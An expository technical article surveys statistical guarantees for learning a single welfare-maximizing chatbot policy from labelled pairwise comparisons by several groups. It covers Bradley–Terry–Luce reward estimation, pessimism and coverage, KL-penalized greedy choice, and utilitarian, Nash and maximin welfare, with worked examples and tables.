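# Statistical guarantees for learning welfare-maximizing policies from multi-group comparison data

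## The problem: one policy from the comparisons of several groups

Learning a welfare-maximizing policy from multi-group comparison data combines machine learning with social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Members of several groups look at pairs of options and record which they prefer. A learning algorithm uses these records to produce a single policy for all the groups, where a policy is a rule for choosing among the options. Because the groups may disagree, the algorithm also needs a welfare function, which combines measures of how well each group fares into one number for the algorithm to maximize. A statistical guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, a given number of comparisons is enough to bring the learned policy within a given distance of the best one.

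Most of the theory is meant for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the usual steps. Developers train a large language model, fit a reward model (a function that scores responses) to people's comparisons, and fine-tune the language model towards responses that score well. They usually fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons at once. Research on the multi-group problem starts from the doubt that one reward model can represent people who want different things.

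### Comparisons, groups and policies

A prompt is what a user types, and a response is a possible answer from the chatbot. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a response that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. A comparison records which of two responses to a prompt a person preferred and, in labelled data, the person's group. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) assumes M groups with n comparisons each, for a total of N = Mn.

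Datasets of roughly this kind exist. Zhang and colleagues released one, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses another, the HUMAINE leaderboard. It holds about 174,000 votes that compare whole language models rather than single responses, and it records each voter's age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation. The theory assumes equal n for convenience, but in the part of HUMAINE that the analysis keeps, the largest ethnic group cast 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392.

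The theory treats each group, whether a single person or a whole country, as having one lasting set of preferences. But when Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, they found large differences in preferences within each one. A country such as Brazil is therefore only approximately a group in the theory's sense.

The dataset is also offline, meaning that it is collected before learning starts and the algorithm cannot ask for more comparisons. It may therefore include few or no comparisons of some responses a policy could give. Language models usually write the candidate responses, and if the model never writes the reply that affirms the user's faith, the comparisons cannot show who would have wanted it, however many there are. The standard approach to such sparse data is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the worst rewards that are plausible given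 the data.

The output is one policy that does not adapt to the group of the person asking. For each prompt, it gives either a fixed response, in which case the policy is deterministic, or a lottery over responses.

### From comparisons to rewards

To learn anything general from the records, the theory needs an assumption that links choices to preferences. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Each group m has a reward function R_m, which assigns a number to every response a to a prompt s, and a member of the group prefers response a to response b with probability

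P(a preferred to b) = σ(R_m(s, a) − R_m(s, b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic function. If a group gives one response a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 1/2, the difference is 1/2, and its members choose the better response with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62. A difference of 1 raises the probability to 0.73 and a difference of 3 to 0.95.

Under this formula, people choose less consistently the closer two responses are in reward, so the frequency of their choices indicates how strongly they prefer one response to the other, as well as which one they prefer. The probabilities depend only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to all of a group's rewards leaves every probability unchanged, so the group's zero cannot be determined from comparisons. Some welfare functions need a zero, and Zhong and colleagues supply one for Nash welfare by subtracting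 the group's lowest reward on each prompt.

A chatbot can give far too many responses for anyone to estimate a separate reward for each. The theory therefore adds a linear reward model:

R_m(s, a) = θ_m · φ(s, a).

Here φ is the feature map, a known function that turns a prompt and response into d numbers, and θ_m is group m's list of d weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Learning a group's preferences now means estimating its d weights, which can also be used to score responses that nobody compared. Zhu and colleagues explain that the features of a language model usually come from a pre-trained model with its last layer removed. They also note that the theory simplifies by holding the features fixed, whereas in InstructGPT, the OpenAI system on which they base their description, the features keep changing while the reward model trains.

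### Suboptimality and how to read a guarantee

The value of a policy π to group m, written V_m(π), is the expected reward that the policy gives to the group, averaged over prompts and over any lottery in the policy. A welfare function W then combines V_1, …, V_M. Utilitarian welfare is their average, Nash welfare their geometric mean, and maximin welfare the lowest of them. Leximin also starts from the lowest value but breaks ties by the second lowest, and so on. The suboptimality of a learned policy is the shortfall in welfare from the best available policy:

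Suboptimality(π̂) = max over π of W(V_1(π), …, V_M(π)) − W(V_1(π̂), …, V_M(π̂)).

The hat marks what an algorithm has computed from data. If the best policy achieves a maximin welfare of 0.50 and the learned policy 0.42, the suboptimality is 0.08. Both welfare values depend on the true rewards, which nobody observes, so the theory can only bound the suboptimality.

Such bounds take the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ...", where the probability is over the random draw of the data. As a simpler example, suppose that members of one group compare the same two responses n times, and that the true probability of preferring the first is p. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the observed share lies within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of p with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.043. If researchers repeatedly collected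 new sets of 1,000 comparisons, the share would fall within 0.043 of p in at least 95% of the sets. Raising the probability to 99% widens the margin only to 0.051, but halving the margin requires four times as many comparisons.

Sample complexity is the same relation solved for n. It is the number of comparisons that suffices, or that any algorithm needs, for a given error and δ. In the simple case, 18,445 comparisons suffice for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability. Bounds on suboptimality usually leave a constant factor unspecified, so they show how the error scales with quantities such as n, d and M, but a developer could not use them to calculate how many comparisons to collect.

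### Two groups and three options

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues offered people two responses from opposite poles of a value dimension, a balanced response in between, and a language model's default answer. A small example without the default answer shows why group labels are useful. Two groups of equal size see one prompt and three responses, the opposites A and B and the compromise C. Group 1 assigns a reward of 1 to A, 1/2 to C and 0 to B. Group 2 assigns 0 to A, 1/2 to C and 1 to B.

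Suppose first that the algorithm pools the comparisons and ignores the group labels. Between A and C, members of group 1 pick A with probability σ(1/2) ≈ 0.62 and members of group 2 with probability σ(−1/2) ≈ 0.38, which average to exactly one half. The same happens with B and C, and with A and B, because σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1 for every x. A single reward function fitted to the pooled data therefore gives all three options the same reward, and more data will not change this.

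With labels, the algorithm can estimate each group's rewards separately and apply a welfare function to them.

| Option | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Nash and maximin welfare both select C. Utilitarian welfare ties all three, so in this example the group labels help only an algorithm with a different objective, such as Nash or maximin welfare.

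It also depends on the kind of policy. A coin flip between A and B gives each group an expected reward of 1/2, which is as good as C by every column of the table, and so does a uniform draw from all three options. An algorithm that responded to the pooled tie by randomizing evenly would therefore reach the optimum without the labels. The labels help when the policy must commit to one response, because an algorithm with pooled data would then choose C only by chance. The reward-based analysis of Zhong and colleagues concerns such deterministic policies.

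### When pooled comparisons do find the compromise

The March 2024 version of the paper by Zhong and colleagues opens with a similar example, in which both groups like the compromise better. Group 1 gives A, C and B the rewards 1, 1 − ε and 0, for some ε between 0 and 1, and group 2 gives them 0, 1 − ε and 1. The paper argues that pooled comparisons again cannot separate the options, that a single reward function therefore leads to a uniform draw with an average reward below 2/3, and that separate reward functions would lead to an option with an average reward of 1 − ε. (The text names this option as B, but the figure belongs to C.)

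Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which the same paper goes on to assume, the first step fails. When C meets A, group 1 picks C with probability σ(−ε) and group 2 with probability σ(1 − ε), so the pooled share for C is

½ [σ(−ε) + σ(1 − ε)].

This exceeds one half exactly when σ(1 − ε) > 1 − σ(−ε). The right-hand side equals σ(ε), and σ is increasing, so the condition is 1 − ε > ε, or ε < 1/2. By symmetry, C beats B under the same condition, while A and B remain tied.

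| ε | Pooled share choosing C over A | Average reward of C | Average reward of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 59.3% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 51.2% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 45.3% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

For small ε, which the example requires, pooling finds the compromise without any labels. The paper's claim would be right if members of each group always chose the option with the higher reward, because the population would then split evenly between C and A for any ε. Logistic noise breaks the tie in C's favor. Group 2 strongly prefers C to A and chooses it fairly reliably, while group 1 slightly prefers A and chooses it only a little more often than C.

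The first example is the special case ε = 1/2, and the pooled preference between C and A is weak near that value. By Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05, about 214 pooled comparisons of C with A are enough to put C ahead when ε = 0.1, and about 13,400 are enough when ε = 0.45. When ε is above 1/2, the pooled data and utilitarian welfare both favour A and B over C. Maximin and Nash welfare still select C among the deterministic policies, so under those two criteria an algorithm without group labels would get the answer wrong however much data it had.

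The pooled comparisons in the table always favour the higher average reward because the example is symmetric. Pooling also roughly matches utilitarian welfare when differences in reward are small, because the logistic function is close to a straight line near zero, but not when they are large. If one of three equal groups prefers X to Y by 10 units of reward and the other two prefer Y to X by 2 units each, average reward favours X by 2 units. Yet 59% of the pooled choices go to Y, because the first group's probability of choosing X cannot exceed 1, however strong its preference. Maximizing utilitarian welfare can therefore require group labels too.

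### The first papers, in 2024

Three teams began research on this subject in 2024, each with a different question. Zhong and colleagues asked how to train a model to suit groups with differing preferences when the data include labels. They estimated each group's reward function, combined these using a welfare function, and bounded the number of comparisons required.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single reward function cannot be enough for a diverse population. Its method treats each person's group as hidden, so it must infer the groups and their reward functions together from comparisons without group labels. It then aims for maximin welfare.

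In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked when to give people separate models and how to combine their preferences if everyone must share one. Each person may supply too few comparisons to train a separate model. If everyone shares a model, people who know how the system will combine their answers may have reason to misreport them. Park and colleagues describe the other two papers as independent of their own, which may explain why the three differ in their assumptions about labels, rewards and welfare.

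## Pessimism and coverage with a single group

With one group, no interests conflict. The best policy gives each prompt the response with the highest reward, and the only obstacle is inferring the rewards from a limited set of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues worked out which guarantees are possible with a fixed set of comparisons in this case. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the revised version of their multi-party paper, builds on that analysis for several groups.

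### Estimating the weights

For record i, let x_i be the feature difference, meaning the features of one response minus those of the other. If θ* is the group's true list of weights, a member chooses the first response with probability σ(θ*·x_i). Maximum likelihood estimation picks the weights θ̂ that make the observed choices most probable. Equivalently, θ̂ minimizes the average loss

ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σ_i log σ(±θ·x_i),

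with a plus sign if the member chose the first response and a minus sign otherwise.

The accuracy of θ̂ depends on which pairs people saw. If the two responses in every pair differ only in length, the records determine the weight on length and nothing else. Zhu and colleagues describe the data by a matrix, the covariance of the feature differences:

Σ = (1/n)(x_1 x_1ᵀ + … + x_n x_nᵀ).

For any error u in the weights, the quantity ‖u‖_Σ = √(uᵀΣu) is the root-mean-square of u·x_i over the records. So ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ is the typical error in the estimated reward differences, for the pairs in the data. Their lemma states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

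‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (C/γ) √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C is an unspecified constant and γ depends on the range of the rewards. (If the data contain no information about some combination of features, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, which adds a small term to the bound.)

The proof combines the slope and the curvature of ℓ. The slope at θ*, call it g, is an average of n independent noise terms with mean zero. Measured in the norm of Σ⁻¹, it is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n) with high probability. The curvature is at least γΣ, because each record contributes x_i x_iᵀ times the slope of the logistic function, which is never below γ. Since θ̂ minimizes ℓ, ℓ(θ̂) cannot exceed ℓ(θ*), and a second-order expansion gives

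(γ/2) ‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_Σ ≤ −g·(θ̂ − θ*) ≤ ‖g‖_{Σ⁻¹} ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ.

Dividing both sides by (γ/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ yields the lemma.

### The cost of a wide reward range

If D is the largest possible difference in reward between two responses, then γ = 1/(2 + e^D + e^(−D)). Zhu and colleagues limit the length of the feature vectors to L and the length of the weight vector to B. Their lemma has LB in place of D, but their proof uses 2LB, which is correct because the difference between two feature vectors can have length 2L. The bound on the error is proportional to 1/γ, so the number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given error is proportional to 1/γ².

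| Largest difference D | How often the better response wins at D | 1/γ | Comparisons relative to D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 19 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 875 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 19 million |

When nearly all choices favor one option, they carry little information about the size of the difference. With D = 5 and 300 comparisons of the same pair, about two choices dissent, too few to tell whether the difference is 4 or 6.

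The table probably overstates the number of comparisons needed. For a single pair with a true difference of D, the large-sample variance of the estimated difference is 1/(γn), so the number needed grows as 1/γ rather than 1/γ². *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound in which the number grows roughly as e^D. It also cites a conjecture that some exponential dependence is unavoidable with offline data.

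The bound also grows with the number of features. Language models with about 8 billion parameters often have 4,096 features in their last layer. With that many features and C = 1, D = 1 and δ = 0.05, the lemma bounds the typical error at 0.67 for the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment, treated as one group. This is two thirds of the largest difference that D allows, though the real error may be far smaller.

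### Why the highest estimate can mislead

The obvious way to use θ̂ is greedy choice, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example in which greedy choice fails for any amount of data. The example has one prompt, four responses and two relevant features, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃. No comparison includes a₄, the best response.

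Although a₂'s reward is 1 lower than a₃'s, a₂ wins their only comparison with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. When this happens, the likelihood keeps rising with the first weight, so only the example's limit on the size of the weights, about 1.36, keeps the estimate from growing further.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimate after a₂ wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
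| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Greedy choice now selects a₁ and loses 1.0 compared with a₄. More comparisons of a₁ with a₂ do not help, so the expected suboptimality stays above a quarter however large n becomes. (Zhu and colleagues state the weaker figure of 0.1.)

This is consistent with the lemma. The first weight is wrong by 2.36, but only one record in n depends on it, so it contributes 2.36/√n to the root-mean-square error, or 0.02 at n = 10,000. The estimate is accurate on average over the records, but the greedy policy chooses the responses for which the estimate is inaccurate. Zhu and colleagues also simulated the example 100 times at each of several sample sizes between 10 and 500. The estimation error shrank as n grew, but the greedy policy did not improve.

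### Pessimism and the three-term argument

Pessimism replaces the single estimate θ̂ with a confidence set of all weights θ satisfying ‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ ≤ f, where the radius f is the right-hand side of the lemma. By the lemma, this set contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ. It is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions with many comparisons and long in directions with few. The constant C is unknown, so we use f = 4/√n for illustration. At n = 10,000, the ellipsoid in the example extends 0.04 from its centre along the second weight and 4 along the first.

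Let φ̄(π) be the average features of the responses that policy π gives, so that its value is V(π) = θ*·φ̄(π). The pessimistic value is the lowest that any weights in the confidence set allow:

V_low(π) = min_θ θ·(φ̄(π) − v) = θ̂·(φ̄(π) − v) − f ‖φ̄(π) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

The vector v is a reference point, needed because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Suppose the only two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their first features are equal, so the data contain no information about that feature's weight, and the worst-case value of either response on its own is arbitrarily low. Subtracting v = (1, 0) from each feature vector removes the first feature. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

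In the four-response example, with a₃ as the reference, the pessimistic values are 1.46 − 4.00 = −2.54 for a₁, −2.64 for a₂, 0 for a₃, and 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 for a₄. The algorithm therefore chooses a₄, the best response.

To prove that this works in general, let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one that maximizes V_low, and write V′(π) for θ*·(φ̄(π) − v), the true value relative to the reference. The suboptimality of π̂ splits into three terms:

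V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V′(π*) − V_low(π*)] + [V_low(π*) − V_low(π̂)] + [V_low(π̂) − V′(π̂)].

- V_low(π*) − V_low(π̂) is at most zero because π̂ maximizes V_low.
- V_low(π̂) − V′(π̂) is at most zero whenever the confidence set contains θ*, because V_low is then a minimum over a set that includes the truth.
- V′(π*) − V_low(π*) equals (θ* − θ)·(φ̄(π*) − v) for the worst θ in the set. Both θ* and θ lie within f of θ̂, so they are at most 2f apart, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the term by 2f ‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

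With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2f × ‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

If the algorithm maximized the estimated value instead, V_low(π̂) − V′(π̂) would become the amount by which the algorithm overestimates the chosen policy's value. That amount can be positive, and maximization tends to select policies whose values are overestimated. A guarantee for greedy choice would therefore need data on every policy that the algorithm might choose. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, uses Go to explain why this requirement is hard to meet: almost every position is reachable under some policy. Pessimism needs data only on π*, the policy that the algorithm should have chosen. The argument also works with any other policy in place of π*, so the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

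### The coverage coefficient

The factor ‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹} is the coverage coefficient. Suppose there are three responses with unrelated features. People compare the best response with a reference response in a share q of the records, and the third response with the reference in the rest. The coverage coefficient is then 1/√q. With f = 4/√n as before, the guarantee is as follows.

| Share q | Coverage coefficient | Bound on suboptimality at n = 10,000 | Comparisons for a bound of 0.1 |
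|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.11 | 12,800 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 0.25 | 64,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.80 | 640,000 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 2.5 | 6,400,000 |

Only the product nq matters here, because the other comparisons contain no information about the best response. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the bound in the last row is vacuous.

Coverage concerns features, though, not the responses themselves. In the four-response example, nobody compared a₄, yet its coverage coefficient is √(n/(n − 1)), close to the ideal value of 1, because the feature difference between a₄ and a₃ equals that between a₁ and a₂, which people compared n − 1 times. This benefit comes from the linear reward model and disappears if the model is wrong about a₄.

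Zhu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. For d > 6, any Λ ≥ 2 and n at least a constant times dΛ², they construct a family of problems with coverage coefficients of at most Λ. Every algorithm has a suboptimality of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem in the family. Each of d/3 prompts has two good responses that differ slightly in reward, and one of them appears in only a fraction 2/Λ² of the prompt's comparisons, too few to tell which is better. Pessimism therefore has the best possible dependence on n, d and coverage, up to constants. Because the rewards in the construction are small, the result leaves open whether the exponential factor 1/γ is necessary.

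### Rewards that are not linear

The confidence ellipsoid relies on linear rewards. When Zhu and colleagues allow other smooth reward functions, their bound on the error in the weights gains a term that does not shrink as n grows. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by bounding errors in reward differences instead of errors in weights. Its confidence set contains every reward function in a chosen class, such as a set of neural networks, whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the maximum. The algorithm selects the policy with the highest worst-case value over this set, measured relative to a reference distribution of responses that serves the same purpose as v.

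Their bound has the same form as before, with d replaced by the logarithm of the suitably defined size of the class. For linear rewards, the two agree up to logarithmic factors. The coverage coefficient becomes a worst-case ratio over functions in the class. The ratio divides a function's error in the average reward difference between the target policy and the reference by its root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data. If the target is the reference, the coefficient is zero. So if the reference is the policy that produced the data, the learned policy is, with high probability, at least as good as that policy.

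Zhan and colleagues assume that the class contains the true reward function and that rewards are bounded. They also note that finding the best worst-case policy is computationally hard in general and propose an approximation.

Zhan and colleagues find a further difficulty when a policy builds a response in many steps and people compare only the finished responses. Suppose that each choice the target policy makes is at most 1.1 times as probable under that policy as in the data. Over 100 steps, the ratio for whole responses can reach 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800, and the number of comparisons in the bound grows in proportion to this ratio. They prove that when the data are guaranteed to cover individual steps but not whole responses, there are problems on which the suboptimality of any algorithm stays above a fixed level for every n.

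### Greedy choice under a KL penalty

Chatbot developers usually maximize the estimated reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, typically the model before this stage of training. The penalty is (1/η) KL(π, π₀), where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) over the responses that π gives. A larger η means a weaker penalty. Zhu and colleagues regard such penalties as a practical form of pessimism, because the penalties keep the policy close to responses that the data cover.

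*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that greedy choice is enough with this penalty. The best policy for a reward function R then chooses each response with probability proportional to π₀(a|s) e^(ηR(s,a)). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^η times as probable as under π₀, so an overrated response cannot receive most of the probability unless π₀ already gives it high probability or η is large. The penalty also makes the policy change smoothly with the estimated rewards. Near the optimum, small changes in the policy hardly affect the penalized value, so the loss is proportional to the square of the estimation error. The number of comparisons needed for a suboptimality of ε therefore grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

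The result requires a finite class of reward functions that contains the true one. The data must also cover pairs of responses drawn from π₀. The four-response example fails this condition if π₀ gives a₄ positive probability, because no record includes a₄ and the coverage coefficient that Wu and colleagues use is then infinite. The number of comparisons includes a factor of 6ηe^(2η+1), which is 121 for η = 1 but 1.8 million for η = 5. Their simulations used η = 1 and let the algorithm collect new comparisons as it learned, so they did not test greedy choice on a fixed dataset.

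Suboptimality also means something different here, because it refers to the penalized value. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and π₀ gives that response 1% of the time. With η = 5, the best penalized policy gives it only 60% of the time, even if the rewards are known exactly.

Pessimism still helps under the penalty. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) cites a pessimistic method whose error bound grows only in proportion to η. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) reports the same pattern for multi-step decisions, where the 1/ε rate holds without pessimism, but adding pessimism removes an explicit exponential dependence on the penalty parameter and the number of steps.

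*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that under a KL penalty, every method needs a number of samples at least proportional to the coverage coefficient of the best policy times the smaller of η/ε and 1/ε². For ε = 0.01 and η = 5, η/ε is 500 and 1/ε² is 10,000, so the smaller factor is 500. Once η exceeds 1/ε (100 in this example), the penalty is too weak to improve the rate.

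### Pessimism from an ensemble

A confidence ellipsoid is hard to compute for a large neural network. Barla and colleagues instead obtain pessimism by building on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They split the comparisons into L parts and train one policy on each. After a correction that puts the policies on a common scale, they score each response by the lowest probability any policy gives it, and draw responses in proportion to these scores. Each comparison belongs to only one part, so a lucky win like that of a₂ can inflate a response's probability under only one policy.

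Like that of Zhu and colleagues, their guarantee depends on the coverage of a single comparison policy, and it does not require knowing how the responses in the data arose. But it applies only to a finite set of prompts and responses with no features to connect them. The number of comparisons it needs grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses, which is far too many for free-form text. L must also be large enough for the lowest score to be reliably pessimistic. For 100 prompts with 10 responses each and δ = 0.05, their formula gives L = 43.

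In their experiments with language models, an ensemble of 2 or 3 policies was enough. Ordinary DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while the ensemble's levelled off. The ensemble's best win rate was 76.1% with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model. The corresponding figures for χ²PO, a pessimistic variant of DPO whose guarantee requires knowing the distribution of the responses, were 70.7% and 82.8%. With two of the models, using more policies made the results worse because each policy then had fewer comparisons to learn from.

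## Utilitarian, Nash, maximin and leximin welfare as targets of estimation

When groups want different things, the best policy depends on the welfare function as well as on each group's rewards. The welfare function also determines how much an estimation error matters. With ten groups, an error of 0.01 in one group's value changes utilitarian welfare by 0.001, but it can change Nash welfare by more than 0.6.

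### The power-mean family

Three of the four objectives belong to one family. For positive group values and a power p of at most 1, the power mean is

W_p = [(V_1^p + … + V_M^p) / M]^(1/p).

The power mean of the group values V_1, …, V_M with exponent p equals utilitarian welfare at p = 1. It approaches Nash welfare, (V_1 × … × V_M)^(1/M), as p approaches 0, and maximin welfare as p falls towards −∞. Lower values of p give more weight to groups with low values.

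Zhong and colleagues take the family from the economist Hervé Moulin, along with six axioms that single it out. One axiom requires that welfare not fall when a better-off group passes some value to a worse-off one without the two changing places, which rules out powers above 1. Another requires that a group with the same value under two policies have no influence on the choice between them. Maximin violates this axiom, because a third group that gets 0 under both policies makes maximin welfare 0 whether the other two groups get 1 each or 2 each. Leximin satisfies it but violates the continuity axiom, which matters a great deal for estimation.

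Hossain, Micha and Shah (2021), in *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, give an example in which the objectives lead to different choices. Four people get a reward of 1 from the first of two options and 0 from the second, and six people get the reverse. A lottery that picks the first option with probability x gives each of the four an expected reward of x and each of the six an expected reward of 1 − x. For p below 1, the lottery that maximizes p-mean welfare satisfies x/(1 − x) = (4/6)^(1/(1−p)).

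| Power p | Objective | Best probability of the first option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Utilitarian | 0% |
| 1/2 | | 31% |
| 0 | Nash | 40% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 45% |
| −∞ | Maximin | 50% |

If each person is treated as a group, maximizing utilitarian welfare leaves the minority with nothing, while maximizing Nash welfare gives each camp a chance proportional to its size. Hossain and colleagues adopt Nash welfare as a middle ground between the average and the minimum. If the two camps are the groups, maximizing Nash welfare too gives each camp a 50% chance, and every lottery has the same utilitarian welfare.

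Except under utilitarian welfare, the objective also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after applying the welfare function. V_m is already an average over prompts, so W(V_1, …, V_M) lets a group's high reward on one prompt offset its low reward on another. In their March 2024 version, Zhong and colleagues instead multiply the groups' rewards on each prompt and then average the products. For example, if two prompts are equally common, a policy might give the groups rewards of (1, 0) on one and (0, 1) on the other. Both group values are 1/2 and so is their geometric mean, but the product is 0 on each prompt. The per-prompt objective therefore favors policies that compromise on every prompt.

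### How errors in group values reach welfare

If an algorithm's estimate of welfare is within η of the truth for every policy, the policy with the highest estimate falls short of the best by at most 2η. The algorithm can underrate the best policy by η and overrate the chosen one by η. What remains is to find η from the errors e_1, …, e_M in the group values. For small errors, the slope of the power mean gives the answer:

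∂W_p/∂V_m = (1/M) × (W_p/V_m)^(1−p).

For utilitarian welfare, the slope is 1/M for every group, so the error in welfare is exactly the average of the e_m. Independent errors partly cancel when averaged, so if ten groups have independent estimates, each with a standard error of 0.05, the standard error of their average is 0.016.

For maximin welfare, the error is at most the largest |e_m|. If group k has the lowest true value, V_k, then the lowest estimate is no higher than the estimate for k, which exceeds V_k by at most the largest |e_m|. Exchanging truth and estimate in this argument bounds the error in the other direction. Here errors do not cancel, and they also bias the estimate downward, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to have a negative error. If ten groups have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.05, the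 lowest estimate is on average 0.077 too low. With a hundred groups, it is 0.125 too low.

For Nash welfare, the slope is W/(M·V_m), which grows without bound as V_m approaches zero. For example, if one group's value is ε and all the others are 1, Nash welfare is ε^(1/M).

| Value ε of one group | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
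| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ten groups, nine of them at value 1, raising the tenth group's value from 0 to 0.0001 raises Nash welfare from 0 to about 0.40. At 0.0001, the slope of Nash welfare in that group's value is about 398, compared with 0.1 for utilitarian welfare. The jump is larger with more groups, even though each group then has less weight in the geometric mean.

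The slope of the welfare function is unlimited for every power from 0 up to (but not including) 1, whereas for negative powers p it never exceeds M^(1/|p|). With ten groups, that limit is 10 for the harmonic mean and 1 for maximin, so concern for the worst-off does not by itself make the slope unlimited. The slope of Nash welfare is also limited when every group's value stays above some positive floor v. If values lie between v and 1, the error in Nash welfare is at most the average of the |e_m| divided by v. With a floor of 0.2, this bound is five times the bound for utilitarian welfare.

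The difficulty remains under pessimism. For a single prompt, a response's pessimistic Nash score is zero if some plausible parameters make it at least one group's worst response. With many groups and little data, every response may score zero, and the scores then can't be used to choose among them.

### Nash welfare in multi-agent bandits

The most detailed results on learning Nash welfare come from multi-armed bandits, where an algorithm chooses among K options in each of T rounds. In the multi-agent version, each of M agents receives a reward between 0 and 1 from the chosen option, and the algorithm observes all M rewards. The algorithm's regret is its total shortfall in welfare over the T rounds, so regret divided by T is comparable to suboptimality. The agents correspond to groups, but the algorithm observes numerical rewards instead of comparisons, which makes its task easier.

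Hossain and colleagues define Nash welfare as the product of the agents' expected rewards, without taking the M-th root. The root does not affect which policy is best, but it does affect how errors grow. If a_m and b_m lie between 0 and 1, then

|a_1 × … × a_M − b_1 × … × b_M| ≤ |a_1 − b_1| + … + |a_M − b_M|.

The proof replaces the a's with b's one at a time. Each replacement changes one factor, and the remaining factors are at most 1, so they cannot enlarge the change. The product therefore has no steep region near zero. (The limit of 1 is essential. If nine of ten values equal 2, an error in the tenth changes the product by 512 times as much.)

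Their simplest algorithm tries each option L times and then commits to the lottery with the highest estimated product, so the first stage amounts to collecting an offline dataset. Ignoring logarithms, adding up the M agents' errors bounds the loss per round by a multiple of M/√L. A finer argument, which accounts for independent errors partly canceling, replaces M/√L with √(MK/L). For M = 50 agents, K = 3 options and L = 10,000, the two expressions are 0.50 and 0.12.

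A better algorithm explores and exploits at the same time, choosing lotteries by their estimated product plus a bonus for uncertainty. Its regret grows as MK√T or √M·K^(3/2)·√T, whichever is smaller. *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen, 2022) reduces this to √(MKT) + MK. It also describes a computationally inefficient method with regret √(KT) + M²K, whose main term for large T does not depend on the number of agents, M.

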